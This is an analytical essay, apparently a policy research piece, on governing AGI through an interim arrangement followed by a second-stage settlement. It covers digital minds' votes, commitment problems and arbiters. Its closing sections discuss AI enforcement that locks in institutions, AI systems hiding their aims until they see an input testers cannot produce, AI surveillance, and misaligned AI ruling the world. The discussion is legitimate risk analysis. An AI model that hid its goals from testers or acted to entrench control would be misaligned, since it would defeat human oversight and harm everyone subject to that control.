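Bostrom and Shulman argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, they must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the making of such minds. Shulman and Bostrom's earlier paper, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), points out that ordinary democratic principles would entitle a huge digital majority to political control, including control over property.

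Shulman and Bostrom propose that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. But equal status does not always require identical rules. If humans could duplicate themselves, countries would probably change their constitutions to stop elections going to whoever could afford the most clones. For example, a person might have to share one vote with all their copies. Shulman and Bostrom argue that a rule people would accept for themselves may also be fair for digital minds.

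In the example above, vote-sharing would keep B's total at 40 million votes and stop factions inside B from gaining by making copies. But each digital citizen would have about one thirty-second of a vote after five years, and less than a thousandth after ten. A mind created later would have almost no say because of a choice its creator made.

An interim arrangement could avoid that unfairness by forbidding members to create digital citizens who can vote until the second stage had decided such citizens' status. The ban would not take votes from anyone who already existed, but inspectors might need access to private computers to enforce it.

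Shulman and Bostrom also consider creating a large majority of digital minds that sincerely want to protect human rights and property. They recognise that designing people to consent may be wrong. Designing voters this way would also let their designers choose the result of a vote on a final settlement.

Digital minds could be given legal protection before anyone decides whether they should vote. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that they might own property, make contracts and sue humans who harmed them. It also warns that some rights could make an AI takeover easier by giving AI more legitimate power. Property rights are one example, since digital minds with enough money could influence a settlement even without a vote.

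### A coalition of democracies or every country

MacAskill and Hadshar would have democratic countries govern the project. They argue that including everyone else would add relatively little, because going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten), while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only about one.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on counting gains in multiples. By that measure, a ruling class of 10,000 people is halfway from a dictatorship to a democracy of 100 million. Counting the people who gain representation gives the opposite result. Replacing a dictator with a coalition of the eight countries that MacAskill and Hadshar consider most likely to join would give about 750 million people a say. Extending the coalition to the whole world would add more than 7 billion.

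They count in multiples because they care about moral diversity. A wider range of views makes it more likely that at least some decision-makers are thoughtful, and allows compromises between different moral outlooks. This benefit shrinks as numbers grow. If 1 per cent of people were especially thoughtful, a random group of 1,000 would almost certainly include some. But a coalition is not a random group, and the eight countries (the founders in MacAskill's draft treaty, minus New Zealand) include none in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, and none with a Muslim majority. Another 100 million people from similar countries might add few new moral views, whereas India or Nigeria could add many.

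Avoiding autocracy could still matter more than including everyone. The two goals conflict only if including everyone makes autocracy more likely, and MacAskill and Hadshar give two reasons to think it might. First, the United States might refuse to share power so widely and build AGI alone. Second, in a survey they cite of 24 countries, 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the likely coalition countries.

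The American objection is the stronger of the two. The survey did not cover China or Russia, and people who would like a strong leader at home might not want a foreign one to control superintelligence. A strong leader from one country would also need support from many other countries to take over a worldwide body.

According to Forethought, a coalition would be more feasible than a project led by the United Nations, would make fewer concessions to authoritarian countries, and would be less vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council. But it would also be less legitimate and less likely to include China, and excluding China could lead to a race or a conflict.

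One argument for including everyone is that both the all-affected and the all-subjected principles support it if the project might end up governing the world. Another is that excluded countries would have more reason to steal the models or attack the data centres. A vote would also let these countries defend whatever benefits the project had promised them.

Miller thinks a democratic unit should promote political equality and solidarity among its members, but 8 billion strangers may not have enough solidarity to accept being outvoted by one another. Admitting every government would not represent every person, because dictators' votes would not express the views of the people they rule.

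Much of this conflict is about the interim stage, when speed and American consent matter most. A small coalition could run the project during that stage if its founding agreement guaranteed everyone a say in the final settlement. MacAskill and Hadshar's argument about feasibility would then be weaker, though the United States might also resist the guarantee.

### Trustees, reserved shares and citizens' assemblies

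Some constituents will be unable to vote under any rules. A trustee could speak for them, and Arrhenius mentions proxies for future generations as one possibility. Future people are too numerous to represent by headcount, so their trustees would work better if they could delay decisions rather than vote on them. For instance, they could hold up an irreversible decision for two years or refer it to a court.

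The beings that trustees represent cannot vote them out, so it matters a great deal who appoints the trustees. An interim body could choose people who would never object. Trustees for digital minds would also have trouble finding out what their clients wanted. The median expert in *Futures with Digital Minds* expected about 11.5 per cent of digital minds to deny having experiences that they really had.

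Reserved shares guarantee an absent or weak party some resources without giving it a say. Bostrom and Shulman suggest several possible minimums, and they think the case for each is weaker than for the one before. The first is that everybody should have access to an extremely good life. The next is that each person should have at least one quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources, which would total 0.0008 per cent for 8 billion people. The next is that people as a whole should control a significant fraction, such as 10 per cent. They also think it very plausible that past generations should receive some consideration, such as more than 1 per cent of humanity's allocation, to carry out their wishes.

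Resources could be so abundant that even a tiny share would satisfy most people. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving humans everything with giving them 0.01 per cent and leaving the rest to digital minds that gain far more welfare from the same resources. They think the second option might be at least 90 per cent as good as the first from an ordinary human point of view. People would then have much less to fear from losing a vote. However, a share of resources gives its owner no influence over laws, and somebody must still protect that share from stronger parties.

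In a citizens' assembly, ordinary people chosen by lottery receive information about an issue and deliberate on it. In a worldwide assembly of 1,000, only about 95 members would come from the eight likely coalition countries. People in authoritarian states could take part separately from their governments, if those governments let them speak freely. According to the Carnegie Endowment, AI can now support structured discussion among tens of thousands of people instead of dozens. Organisers would have to make sure the AI summarised everyone's views fairly.

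| | Best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees | Future people, animals and others who cannot vote | Their clients cannot dismiss them |
| Reserved shares | Weak parties who mainly need resources | They give no say over the rules |
| Citizens' assemblies | Living people whose governments are absent or undemocratic | Copying could distort the lottery |

A lottery has the same problem with copies as an election. If the organisers drew names from countries A and B after five years, B's citizens would get about 96 per cent of the seats. Assemblies would therefore need a rule about copies before they could include digital minds.

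### How choosing the voters can decide the result

Suppose an interim body wants to approve a plan for dividing the resources of space. Sixty per cent of people in the coalition support the plan, but only 30 per cent of people elsewhere do.

| Electorate | Support for the plan |
|---|---|
| The coalition only | 60% |
| The coalition with 90 per cent of the votes and everyone else with 10 per cent | 57% |
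| Everyone in the world, with equal votes | 33% |

An interim body could get the result it wanted by choosing who votes, without interfering with any ballots. It could even include everyone in the world, as long as it gave outsiders a small enough share of the vote. Advice from advanced AI might make this easier by letting the body predict how each possible electorate would vote before choosing one.

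The interim body could also influence the outcome through what Miller calls scope, the range of issues that voters may decide. Even a fully inclusive electorate would have little power if the interim body had already divided the resources and let it vote only on the tax rate.

No vote can remove the boundary problem, but the founders can decide early who will vote, while they are less sure which voters would favour them. The founding agreement could specify who takes part in the second stage, how their votes count and what they may decide, and forbid the interim body from changing these rules. MacAskill's draft leaves all this open, so whoever controlled the project at the deadline would have a large influence over what the rules would be.

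Future digital minds are harder to provide for, because the founders will not know what kinds will exist. The founders could give equal votes to every human adult alive at the second stage, appoint trustees for digital minds, and require a vote on admitting them by a set date. Existing voters might keep refusing to admit them, as all-male parliaments refused women the vote for decades. The final settlement would need a way to admit new constituents later, even if it were otherwise permanent.

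## Who would hold the strongest party to the second stage

Even careful rules about who votes in the second stage achieve nothing if the strongest member refuses to hold the vote. Political scientists call this a commitment problem: a bargain fails because a party that will grow stronger cannot credibly promise to honour it later. They developed the idea to explain wars, but it also applies to any two-stage settlement in which one side gains strength during the first stage.

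### Why rational governments can miss a good bargain

War is expensive, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should be able to divide what they dispute and save the cost. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two convincing reasons why they may fail to do so. A government may exaggerate its strength or resolve to get better terms, so the other side misjudges it. Or both sides may understand the situation perfectly and still be unable to trust each other to keep the deal.

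Fearon illustrates the lack of trust with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. Meeting repeatedly would not help, because whoever is betrayed first dies and cannot retaliate.

A country starts a preventive war to avoid facing a stronger enemy later. The historian A.J.P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began this way. Fearon points out that a shift in power alone does not explain such a war, since the rising country would gladly make concessions to avoid an attack while it was still weak. But some of those concessions have to come later. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both governments know the rising country's guarantee would be worthless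 once it became dominant.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found a general condition for this kind of failure. At any time, each side can secure a certain amount by fighting, and the two amounts add up to less than the total at stake because fighting destroys some of it. If the rising side's amount is about to grow by more than fighting would destroy, no believable offer will satisfy the other side. In Powell's model of two patient countries, if war destroys a tenth of what is at stake, a shift of just over 11 percentage points in the chance of winning is enough to cause a war.

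*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to a race for superintelligence and argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any country finishes building it.

### A two-period example

Suppose two countries must divide a prize worth 1 during the interim arrangement and another worth 10 once AI has transformed the economy. The winner of a conflict now would take both prizes, and the weaker country would win with probability 0.4. If it waits until AI has transformed the economy, its chance falls to 0.1. Whoever wins a conflict, each country loses an amount equal to a tenth of whatever is at stake.

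Fighting now is worth (0.4 − 0.1) × 11 = 3.3 to the weaker country. Fighting later is worth (0.1 − 0.1) × 10 = 0, so the stronger country does not have to offer the weaker country anything in the second period. The most the weaker country can get from peace is the whole first prize, worth 1, so it does better by fighting now.

The conflict wastes 2.2 of the 11, and the stronger country gets (0.6 − 0.1) × 11 = 5.5 from it. Both countries would do better than by fighting if the weaker one took the first prize and between 2.3 and 4.5 of the second. The stronger country might sincerely want to promise this, but without enforcement it could still keep all 10 when the second period came.

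The calculation assumes that the stronger country makes the last offer. Powell's condition is more favorable to the weaker country, because it allows that country to bargain for everything saved by avoiding a second conflict. In this example the saving is 2, which makes peace worth 3, still slightly less than fighting.

The next table changes one number at a time and again lets the stronger country make the last offer.

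| What changes | Original value | The weaker country accepts peace if it is | What it then gets in the second period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its chance of winning later | 0.1 | At least 0.33 | At least 2.3 |
| Second prize that it is sure to receive | 0 | At least 2.3 | At least 2.3 |
| Its chance of winning now | 0.4 | At most about 0.19 | Nothing |
| Cost of conflict, as a share of the prize | 0.1 | At least about 0.31 | Nothing |
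| Size of the second prize | 10 | At most about 2.3 | Nothing |

Avoiding conflict is therefore much easier than reaching a fair second stage. The losses from a war between nuclear powers would probably be worth far more than 31 per cent of the prize. The weaker country would keep the peace during the interim arrangement and then have to accept whatever the stronger one chose to give it. It would get a share of the second prize only if it kept some power of its own or something enforced the promise.

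Enforcement does not have to be certain. Suppose the stronger country gives up the first prize and promises half of the second. The weaker country does better by accepting if it thinks it has at least a 46 per cent chance of receiving that half.

The example also assumes that victory settles the matter for good. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the standard theory does not specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. For example, bombing a rival's data centres might delay the rival by only a year or two, and then the same shift in power would begin again. The weaker country has less reason to start a conflict that would settle little.

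### Leaders in decline and leaders pulling ahead

At Intelsat, the United States expected its lead in satellites to shrink, so the other members could count on more influence later. In the example, if the weaker country's chance of winning instead rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the stronger one must offer it at least 3 in the second period, so the weaker country can safely sign interim terms that give it very little.

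Decline is also dangerous, because the leader may attack while it is still ahead. In the reversed example, it would get 8.8 from fighting now and at most 8 from peace. It would prefer peace if the losses from conflict were about 14 per cent of the prize or more. Force was never a serious option in the dispute over satellites, so the American decline led only to bargaining.

A leader that expects to pull ahead may still want to sign an agreement if it isn't sure of winning. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a case in which the United States and China have equal chances of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody could stop the winner from taking almost everything. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1, but the two countries could instead agree to take 5,000 each.

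Suppose both governments care about proportional gains, so that going from 10 units to 100 matters as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is then worth the same as a guaranteed 100 units, and the deal is worth fifty times as much. Even a government with a 92 per cent chance of winning would accept an equal split. This result depends heavily on the assumption, because a government that valued every unit equally would value the gamble at 5,000.5 units and see no benefit in the deal.

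A government that has already won is choosing between 5,000 units if it keeps the agreement and 10,000 if it breaks it, whatever its attitude to risk. Its reasons for signing no longer apply, so it will keep the agreement only if something else makes it do so.

### What could back the promise

If the weaker countries controlled the chip supply, they could threaten to stop deliveries to the leader, which would give them power that does not rely on anybody's good faith. But the chips already in data centres would keep working after a cut-off, and a leader that knew the date of the second stage could stockpile more beforehand. An agreement could limit stockpiles and keep one essential step of manufacturing outside the leader's territory until the definitive arrangement took effect.

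Shared shutdown powers, such as the kill switches that MacAskill suggests, would work faster. Forethought considers a version in which each great power can disable the other's AI and leaves its own exposed in return. The ABM Treaty similarly kept both superpowers vulnerable. However, a country that destroyed the gains from the second stage would get none of them itself, so the leader might offer it a token share and expect it to accept. A switch that only paused the system for a month could be more useful, because members could use it repeatedly without giving up their own benefits.

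Verification cannot force anyone to comply, but it gives the others time to respond. Forethought suggests that both powers could grow in step and retaliate against small breaches, much as MacAskill suggested for industry in space. This works only if both care enough about future cooperation and no single breach can be decisive. A later model of Fearon's, which Powell describes, supports taking small steps, because rational countries in the model never fight if each concession changes the balance of power only slightly. A sudden jump in power can still lead to war, though Powell finds that the jump has to be fairly large.

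Small steps have a drawback for the weaker side. In that model, the rising country keeps demanding more but always leaves its rival just enough that fighting is no better than accepting. The weaker side therefore has to retaliate early, over breaches that seem too minor to justify it.

The leader could also pay in advance. Powell shows why this may not be enough. The leader can hand over at most everything that exists today, which is 1 in the example, and the weaker country needs 3.3. A third party could hold money in escrow until the second stage, but it cannot hold wealth that does not exist yet. Shares in an AGI project would grow with the second prize, although the leader might later confiscate them. Chips and copies of the model on other members' soil would be harder to take back. They would also strengthen the other members' position in the second period, but they would spread a dangerous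 technology.

Reputation would do the least to hold the strongest party to the second stage. Governments normally keep agreements partly because they will need partners again, but Forethought points out that neither a bad reputation nor sanctions would matter to a country that could take nearly everything. Reputation matters more while the leading country still needs foreign customers, suppliers and researchers.

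Several weak guarantees might together provide the 46 per cent chance that the weaker country needs, but they would tend to fail at the same time. A secret jump in AI capabilities could defeat the inspectors, make the leader less dependent on imported chips and help it disable the switches.

### Five possible arbiters

An arbiter would decide whether the strongest party had broken its promise. South Africa's Constitutional Court did this successfully, but it had two advantages that international arbiters lack. All the main parties had accepted its authority, and they lived under the same government.

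| Arbiter | Who appoints it | Who can overrule it | Who would obey it |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice | The UN General Assembly and Security Council elect the judges | Nobody formally, but a permanent member can veto enforcement | Countries that value their legal standing |
| Security Council | Five permanent members, and ten that the General Assembly elects | Any permanent member, by veto | Most countries, if the permanent members agree |
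| Expert panel | The parties, or a body they name | A court, on narrow grounds | Parties that a court can reach |
| New treaty body | The members, under whatever rule they adopt | Members with enough votes to amend the treaty | Members that need what the treaty provides |
| AI adjudicator | The parties, by choosing the model and the question | Whoever controls the model and its computers | Parties that have tied money or technology to its rulings |

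The International Court of Justice has independent judges but little power over a superpower. In 1986 it ruled that the United States had acted unlawfully by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. The United States rejected the judgment and then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. The Security Council could not rule against the United States or China, because each has a veto.

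Expert panels are better at technical questions, such as whether a system counts as AGI. O'Keefe's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, a guide to contract law for people planning agreements about advanced AI, explains that in business, the parties agree to be bound by an expert's decision. Under English law, a court is likely to overturn that decision only for reasons such as fraud, bias or a serious departure from the expert's instructions.

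O'Keefe advises against naming the expert years in advance, because that person may die, retire or develop a conflict of interest. The parties should instead name a body to make the appointment. Parties to construction contracts often choose a board of three neutral experts at the start of a project, and the board's rulings can apply until a court or tribunal decides otherwise. Such a board would suit an interim arrangement, since a dangerous training run could stop while the dispute continued. But if the loser ignores a decision by an expert or a board, the winner still has to go to court or arbitration.

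A new treaty body, such as the organisation Finke proposes to judge when limits can be relaxed, could combine technical staff with a political mandate. Its independence would depend on how its judges were appointed. If members chose them by weighted vote, the strongest member might choose most of them. The founders could reduce this risk by appointing the first judges for terms that outlast the interim stage.

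AI adjudicators are the least tested option. Forethought suggests that the parties could choose a model from a developer they both roughly trust, agree in advance how to phrase the question, and ask it on a set date. The model would first have to pass tests of fairness and rigour. It would have no personal ties to either side, and its biases might be easier to audit than a human judge's.

Forethought acknowledges that the parties would have to negotiate over the model and the wording. Each side could keep a sealed copy of an existing model, but that model might be unable to interpret a world that superintelligence had changed. A newer model would do better, but it would probably come from a company in the leading country.

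Some settlements last without an outside guarantor. According to IGCC's *Conflict Resolution in the Age of Disengagement*, most civil wars end without a comprehensive, internationally brokered agreement. Nearly half of these informal endings have not led to renewed civil war, and a third have lasted long-term. But many involved stable front lines, which suggests that neither side was quickly gaining strength.

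An arbiter with no army can still help the weaker parties act together. Without a ruling, each might hesitate to cut off chip supplies because it wasn't sure the others saw a breach. The founders could agree beforehand that a ruling against the leader would automatically suspend shipments or release the keys needed to pause its data centres. Either step would hurt the leader even if it rejected the ruling.

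### O'Keefe's legal toolkit

Even a leader that wanted to comply might not know what it had promised, because the founders would be writing terms for a world they could not picture. Advanced AI could involve all three kinds of uncertainty that O'Keefe distinguishes. People may not know which of several known outcomes will happen, as with a coin toss. They may not know what the possible outcomes are, as when they roll a die with an unknown number of sides. Or they may know what will happen but not what it will be like, as when they travel to Uzbekistan for the first time.

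He recommends that the parties set principles now and agree to be bound by some decisions made later, with better information. He describes five legal tools for this, all of which come from ordinary contracts or treaties and would need adapting.

An option is the simplest arrangement. A landowner might accept $100 to keep an offer to sell at $5,000 open for thirty days. Similarly, a country could pay now for the right to buy 5 per cent of an AGI project at a fixed price after AGI arrived. The country would not have to negotiate again, but it could only accept or refuse those terms.

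Doctrines of impossibility release people from a contract when one of its basic assumptions collapses. Extra cost is not usually enough. In one of O'Keefe's examples, a shipowner must deliver wheat at the agreed price even though the closure of the Suez Canal has lengthened the voyage from 10,000 miles to 13,000. Treaty law has an equivalent rule on fundamental changes of circumstances, which no government has ever invoked successfully in court. A leading country might still claim that superintelligence had changed everything. The founders could weaken this excuse by stating in the treaty that they expected AI to transform the balance of power, so that nobody could call the change unforeseen.

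Contracts can also set a standard of conduct, such as "best efforts", and leave a court to decide what it requires. An American court enforced a duty to market books with professional skill, because the publishing industry had recognised practices. Another refused to enforce an author and publisher's promise to use their best efforts to agree on a renewal, because the court had nothing to measure those efforts against. MacAskill's clause requiring members to make definitive arrangements has the same weakness. The founders could add to it a date for the first draft, a list of who must attend and a minimum share for each member.

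Renegotiation clauses require the parties to talk again if circumstances change, but some tribunals have held that a duty to negotiate does not include a duty to agree. O'Keefe also warns that if one side has become much stronger, the other may not get terms as good as before. He suggests making the stronger side pay heavily if the talks fail. Other members might be unable to collect such a penalty from a superpower, so a deposit they held from the start would be safer.

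The last tool is a decision by a third party, and arbitration is its strongest form. The parties choose the rules and the tribunal, and courts in many countries will enforce the award under the 1958 New York Convention. This makes arbitration useful against companies and investors with assets abroad, but it would do little against a government that could protect its assets by force.

Flexible terms also give a powerful party more room to interpret them in its own favour. The founders should therefore leave open the matters that depend on new knowledge, such as safety tests, and settle at the start the ones that mainly decide who wins and loses.

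### Deals made before AGI

Some bargains are possible only while people are still uncertain about the outcome. For example, nobody will insure a house against a lightning strike that has already happened. Forethought argues that some agreements about the world after AGI also depend on uncertainty, so putting off every important decision would mean losing the chance to make them.

The division of resources between great powers is one example. Individuals could also bet on how much there will be to own. Suppose Beth wants security, while Bill would value each extra million almost as much as his first. Beth could agree to pay Bill if governments allow private ownership of space resources by 2060, and he would pay her otherwise. Two people could also bet on a moral question. Someone who would care much more about doing good if morality is objective could arrange to have more money in that case.

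Courts can enforce private deals, but only up to a point. If governments auctioned space resources, as the United States has auctioned radio frequencies, people could place today's money in escrow and the winner of the deal could use it to bid. But if every citizen received a share of a star, today's money might be trivial by comparison. People would have to pledge their future windfall, and common-law courts generally do not enforce a pledge of income from a contract that doesn't exist yet.

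A more basic worry is that people would sign before they understood what they were giving up. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with hyperinflation, sold theirs almost at once for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. Forethought suggests testing whether people understand a deal, or letting them stake no more than perhaps 10 per cent of their eventual claim.

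The parties could also include an escape clause that would cancel the deal if a future AI model judged the deal to have been badly conceived. The model would have to distinguish a mistake that someone could have recognised at the time from a party's regret that the deal had turned out badly for it. That would be especially hard in a deal between great powers, because whichever side had pulled ahead would have a strong incentive to call an equal split a mistake. The clause would be safer if each side kept a guaranteed minimum share after cancellation.

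An expiry date is a simpler way out of bad terms. Forethought considers an agreement that covers only the resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, with a promise to negotiate the rest near the end of that period. It concedes that the stronger side would get better terms in the later negotiation, and that both sides might race to improve their positions beforehand.

Forethought is more hopeful than not that great powers could enforce an early deal, and considers such deals the most promising kind but also the hardest to achieve. It suggests early deals might cover only who owns resources, not how the owners use them. A two-stage settlement could likewise guarantee each side a minimum share at the start, while neither knows which will need it, and leave most questions about institutions and resource use to the second stage.

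## Whether AI enforcement would make provisional terms permanent

An AI that enforces the agreement might be able to make the strongest party hold the second stage, even if no court or group of allies could. But an AI powerful enough to do that could also keep the interim terms in force long after people wanted to replace them.

### Why institutions have changed so far

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could remove the main causes of political change. One possible cause is the death of rulers. They give the example of the Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten, who tried to stop his people worshipping any god but Aten and gave his monuments names that promised they would last forever. After he died, Egyptians gradually returned to their old religion and demolished many of the monuments. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are unsure how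 much rulers' deaths matter. They cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but also an estimate that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged.

Rulers also depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who have their own goals and can refuse orders. Written rules are too short to cover every case, so later generations decide what they mean. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill credits the US Constitution with helping its founders' liberal values survive for more than 250 years, though in modified form.

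Outsiders cause change too. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years, when Germany lost the war. Japan had almost given up guns but returned to them after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier.

### How AI could remove these causes

Finnveden and colleagues assume that people have built AGI but not superintelligence. They claim only that extremely stable institutions would be possible, not that anyone would build them.

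An AI could preserve far more than a written text could. The founders could train a system to understand their rules and judge new cases, then store copies of its weights. Computers can correct copying errors because they store information as separate digits. If each copy of a digit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong in a year, a majority vote among three copies goes wrong about three times in a million, and a vote among five about once in 100 million. Regular repairs stop errors from building up. The method works only if the errors are independent, so the copies have to be far enough apart that a single event, such as a meteor strike, couldn't destroy them all.

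Even if an AI is stored perfectly, it has to learn as it works, and learning might change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting the original system whenever a hard case comes up and telling it only what it needs to know. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. Several fresh copies could receive the evidence in different orders and compare their conclusions. Copies that had learned little could also supervise those that had been working for a long time.

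The same systems could replace officials and soldiers who might refuse orders, and could watch for challengers. Renting eight A100 chips, which together may match the computation of a human brain, cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, assigning an AI watcher to each of 8 billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's annual output. But the price of computation has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. A 300-fold fall would cut the cost to about $2.3 trillion a year, and AGI might also make the world much richer. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant government could probably manage with far less surveillance, because it would mainly need to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength or escaping into space.

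MacAskill describes several more ways people could entrench themselves. A ruler who stopped ageing, or who trained an AI to imitate him closely, would have no succession problem. He imagines a Stalin who fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers could also design new minds that sincerely supported them, so they would not need to spy on their citizens. Some people might alter their own brains to make a belief unshakeable.

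Finnveden and colleagues are confident in their arguments about storing goals and blocking challengers. They are less sure that people could give AI the right goals and keep those goals from drifting, and they say they cannot rule out every source of drift.

### A constant yearly chance of overthrow

A regime can last for a very long time without being invulnerable. Suppose it faces the same chance *r* of overthrow every year. Its chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*, and half of such regimes will have fallen after ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *r*) years.

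| Yearly chance of overthrow | Half have fallen after about | Still in power after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 years | Practically none |
| 1% | 69 years | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 37% |
| 0.001% | 69,000 years | 99% |

If AI enforcement cut a regime's yearly chance of ending from 1 per cent to 0.001 per cent, a typical regime would last a thousand times longer. But no real regime faces a constant chance, partly because its rulers can use each period in power to make the next one safer. MacAskill describes a world government that is very likely to survive for 10 years, uses them to secure another 20, and uses those to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

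Whether such a government would last forever depends on how its risk of falling changes over time. Suppose the first period is a decade, each later period is twice as long as the one before, and the government has a 10 per cent chance of falling in each. Its risk in the first decade is then about 1 per cent a year. About 35 per cent of such governments would survive the first ten periods, or 10,230 years. Practically none would survive that long if the risk stayed at 1 per cent a year. With a constant 10 per cent risk per period, all of them would still fall eventually, but if the risk per period halved each time, about 81 per cent would never fall.

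The risk could also rise as the governing system ages. Hanson asks in *Will World Government Rot?* whether global governance will decay, as firms, empires, software and legal systems tend to.

A second problem is that nobody knows the starting rate, and using an average of the possible rates can greatly understate a regime's chance of lasting. If the yearly chance of overthrow is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.001 per cent, the regime has almost a 50 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. Using the average of the two rates would put that chance below 1 per cent. A modest probability that AI makes overthrow very rare therefore adds more to the regime's chance of lasting than the average rate would suggest.

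Calendar years may also be the wrong unit. Finnveden and colleagues quote Hanson's suggestion that a typical emulated human mind might experience a thousand years in one calendar year. If political upheavals sped up to match, a government with a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown per year of experience would almost certainly be overthrown within one calendar year. Human leaders might then want much stronger institutions just to keep power, or stay safe, during their own lifetimes.

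### Hanson's reply and the problem of stable goals

*MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Hanson, 2022) disputes an earlier version of MacAskill's argument. Hanson argues that immortality does not keep anyone's values fixed. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change greatly. Software doesn't die either, yet programmers keep changing it and it consistently degrades. Hanson adds that immortality does not give anyone control of the world, since many immortal beings could compete with one another. MacAskill's argument for permanent rule therefore also requires one power to take over, and Hanson doubts that a single AI would suddenly become far more capable than everyone else.

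The comparison with firms and nations is fairly weak, because they change partly through new people taking charge, which AI could prevent. The comparison with software is better. An exact copy of an old program never changes, but it may stop working well as the systems around it change. An AI government would face a similar choice between learning, which might alter its goals, and staying fixed, which would make it less competent. Finnveden and colleagues accept that a sufficiently cautious institution might ban some philosophical inquiry, or even halt technological progress, to avoid questions its original rules could not answer. It could do this safely only if it also held back everyone else, so Hanson's doubts about a takeover are important.

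People might also fail to specify the goals correctly. An AI's instructions refer to concepts such as "citizen" or "weapon", whose meaning could shift as the AI learns more. Tests cannot cover every situation, and an AI with hidden aims could behave well until it saw something the testers could not produce, such as the prime factors of a very large number. Finnveden and colleagues propose inspecting the AI's internal computations and supervising it whenever it receives an unprecedented input. They think people could probably solve this version of the alignment problem with enough time. A dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods because it could prevent anyone from using less trustworthy competing AIs.

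Finnveden and colleagues expect that misaligned AI would probably end up ruling the world if people kept building more capable systems without solving alignment. Failure to control AI would therefore not necessarily bring back ordinary politics.

An interim arrangement needs AI to keep its goals for perhaps five or ten years. The objections about gradual decay therefore matter much less than they would for an arrangement meant to last a million years, but the objections about specification matter more because the first AI enforcers would be the least tested.

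### How AI could enforce an expiry date

In Finnveden and colleagues' account, an AI-run institution would pursue its goals until an outside force stopped it or the goals implied that it should stop. The founders could write an expiry date into those goals.

For example, an agreement might put the most capable models under an interim board for five years. The AI systems that ran and guarded the data centres would follow the board's orders until its term ended. They would then obey only a body chosen under the second-stage rules, and would refuse to help anyone reverse the handover. If the systems worked as intended, the strongest member could not keep control by breaking the agreement, which would solve the commitment problem.

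MacAskill outlines how two countries could enforce a treaty by each verifying that all the other's military and police AI systems and robots were loyal to it. He thinks both might want some such agreements, though not necessarily indefinite ones, to avoid the losses from war or economic conflict. Forethought likewise suggests that AI could enforce a deal even against the interests of the country that built the AI.

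These inspections would have to be more intrusive than those under any arms treaty so far. Inspectors would need to understand a model's weights well enough to find loyalties that its developers had hidden. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside AI models, might eventually make this possible. Inspectors would also have to find every military system, because the leading country could use a secret robot army to overpower the systems that obeyed the treaty. Finnveden and colleagues do not assume that sufficiently stable AI would be available as soon as AGI arrived, but the weaker countries would need the enforcement in place before the leading country pulled far ahead.

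AI enforcement could either protect a planned vote on provisional terms or make those terms permanent. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good for an institution to resist every change except those from approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection, but they recognise that this could require some of the same methods as locking in particular values. An AI that would defend a vote in 2035 against any interference would need only slightly different instructions to defend the interim board forever.

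### Who controls the enforcer

MacAskill expects that, by default, an AGI project's governing board would have the final say over the AI's instructions. If so, the board could delete the expiry date from the provisional terms, and the AI would then enforce the new text as faithfully as the old one. Under one reading of his draft treaty, the United States could make that change alone.

The founders could instead make the expiry date impossible to change, but the AI would then enforce their mistakes too, such as the omission of the founders' consent rule from MacAskill's treaty text. A human court could try to work out what the drafters had meant. An AI could do the same if the founders allowed it to depart from the text, but a government could then try to persuade it to depart from other clauses.

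Many proposed terms depend on events, such as the arrival of AGI, that leave more room for interpretation than a calendar date. If the parties restarted the original AI to decide whether AGI had arrived, it would have no information about the intervening years, and whoever prepared its briefing could influence the ruling. Each party could brief a separate copy, and the copies could then question one another. If the copies still disagreed, the agreement would need a fallback, such as a latest possible date for the second stage.

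Restarting an AI could also be wrong if the AI had interests. Finnveden and colleagues warn that some of their methods would raise severe ethical problems if anyone applied them to human minds. The interpreter might be one of the digital minds whose status the second stage was supposed to decide.

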